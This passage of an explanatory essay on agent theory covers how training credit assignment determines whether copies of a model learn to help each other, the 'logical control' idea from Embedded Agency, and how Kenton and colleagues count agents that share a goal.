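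Sharing parameters does not guarantee that training will favor helping. If the program credits each action only with the reward of the copy that took it, training will reduce helping, because each copy's random choices vary independently of the other's, so the program is in effect testing one copy at a time. If it credits each action with both copies' rewards, training will increase helping. An evolutionary program that compared whole pairs of clones would favor helping even if it scored each clone only by its own reward, since clones with a higher p would also have partners with a higher p. Gradient training can therefore resemble the intervention test more than the recipient's count, depending on how the program assigns credit.

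*Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, mentions the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as completely under its "logical control". An agent that reasoned this way would choose as if it were setting the policy it shares with its copy, so it would help the copy even if it cared only about its own reward. An equally self-interested agent that took its copy's behavior as given would not help.

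Kenton and colleagues' procedure does not settle how many agents there are in such a case, because it assigns all the decisions of two agents with the same goal to a single agent. They treat this as a mistake in their example of a human and a robot that share a goal, and hope to correct it. But one agent may be the better description of two copies of one model working toward the same result.
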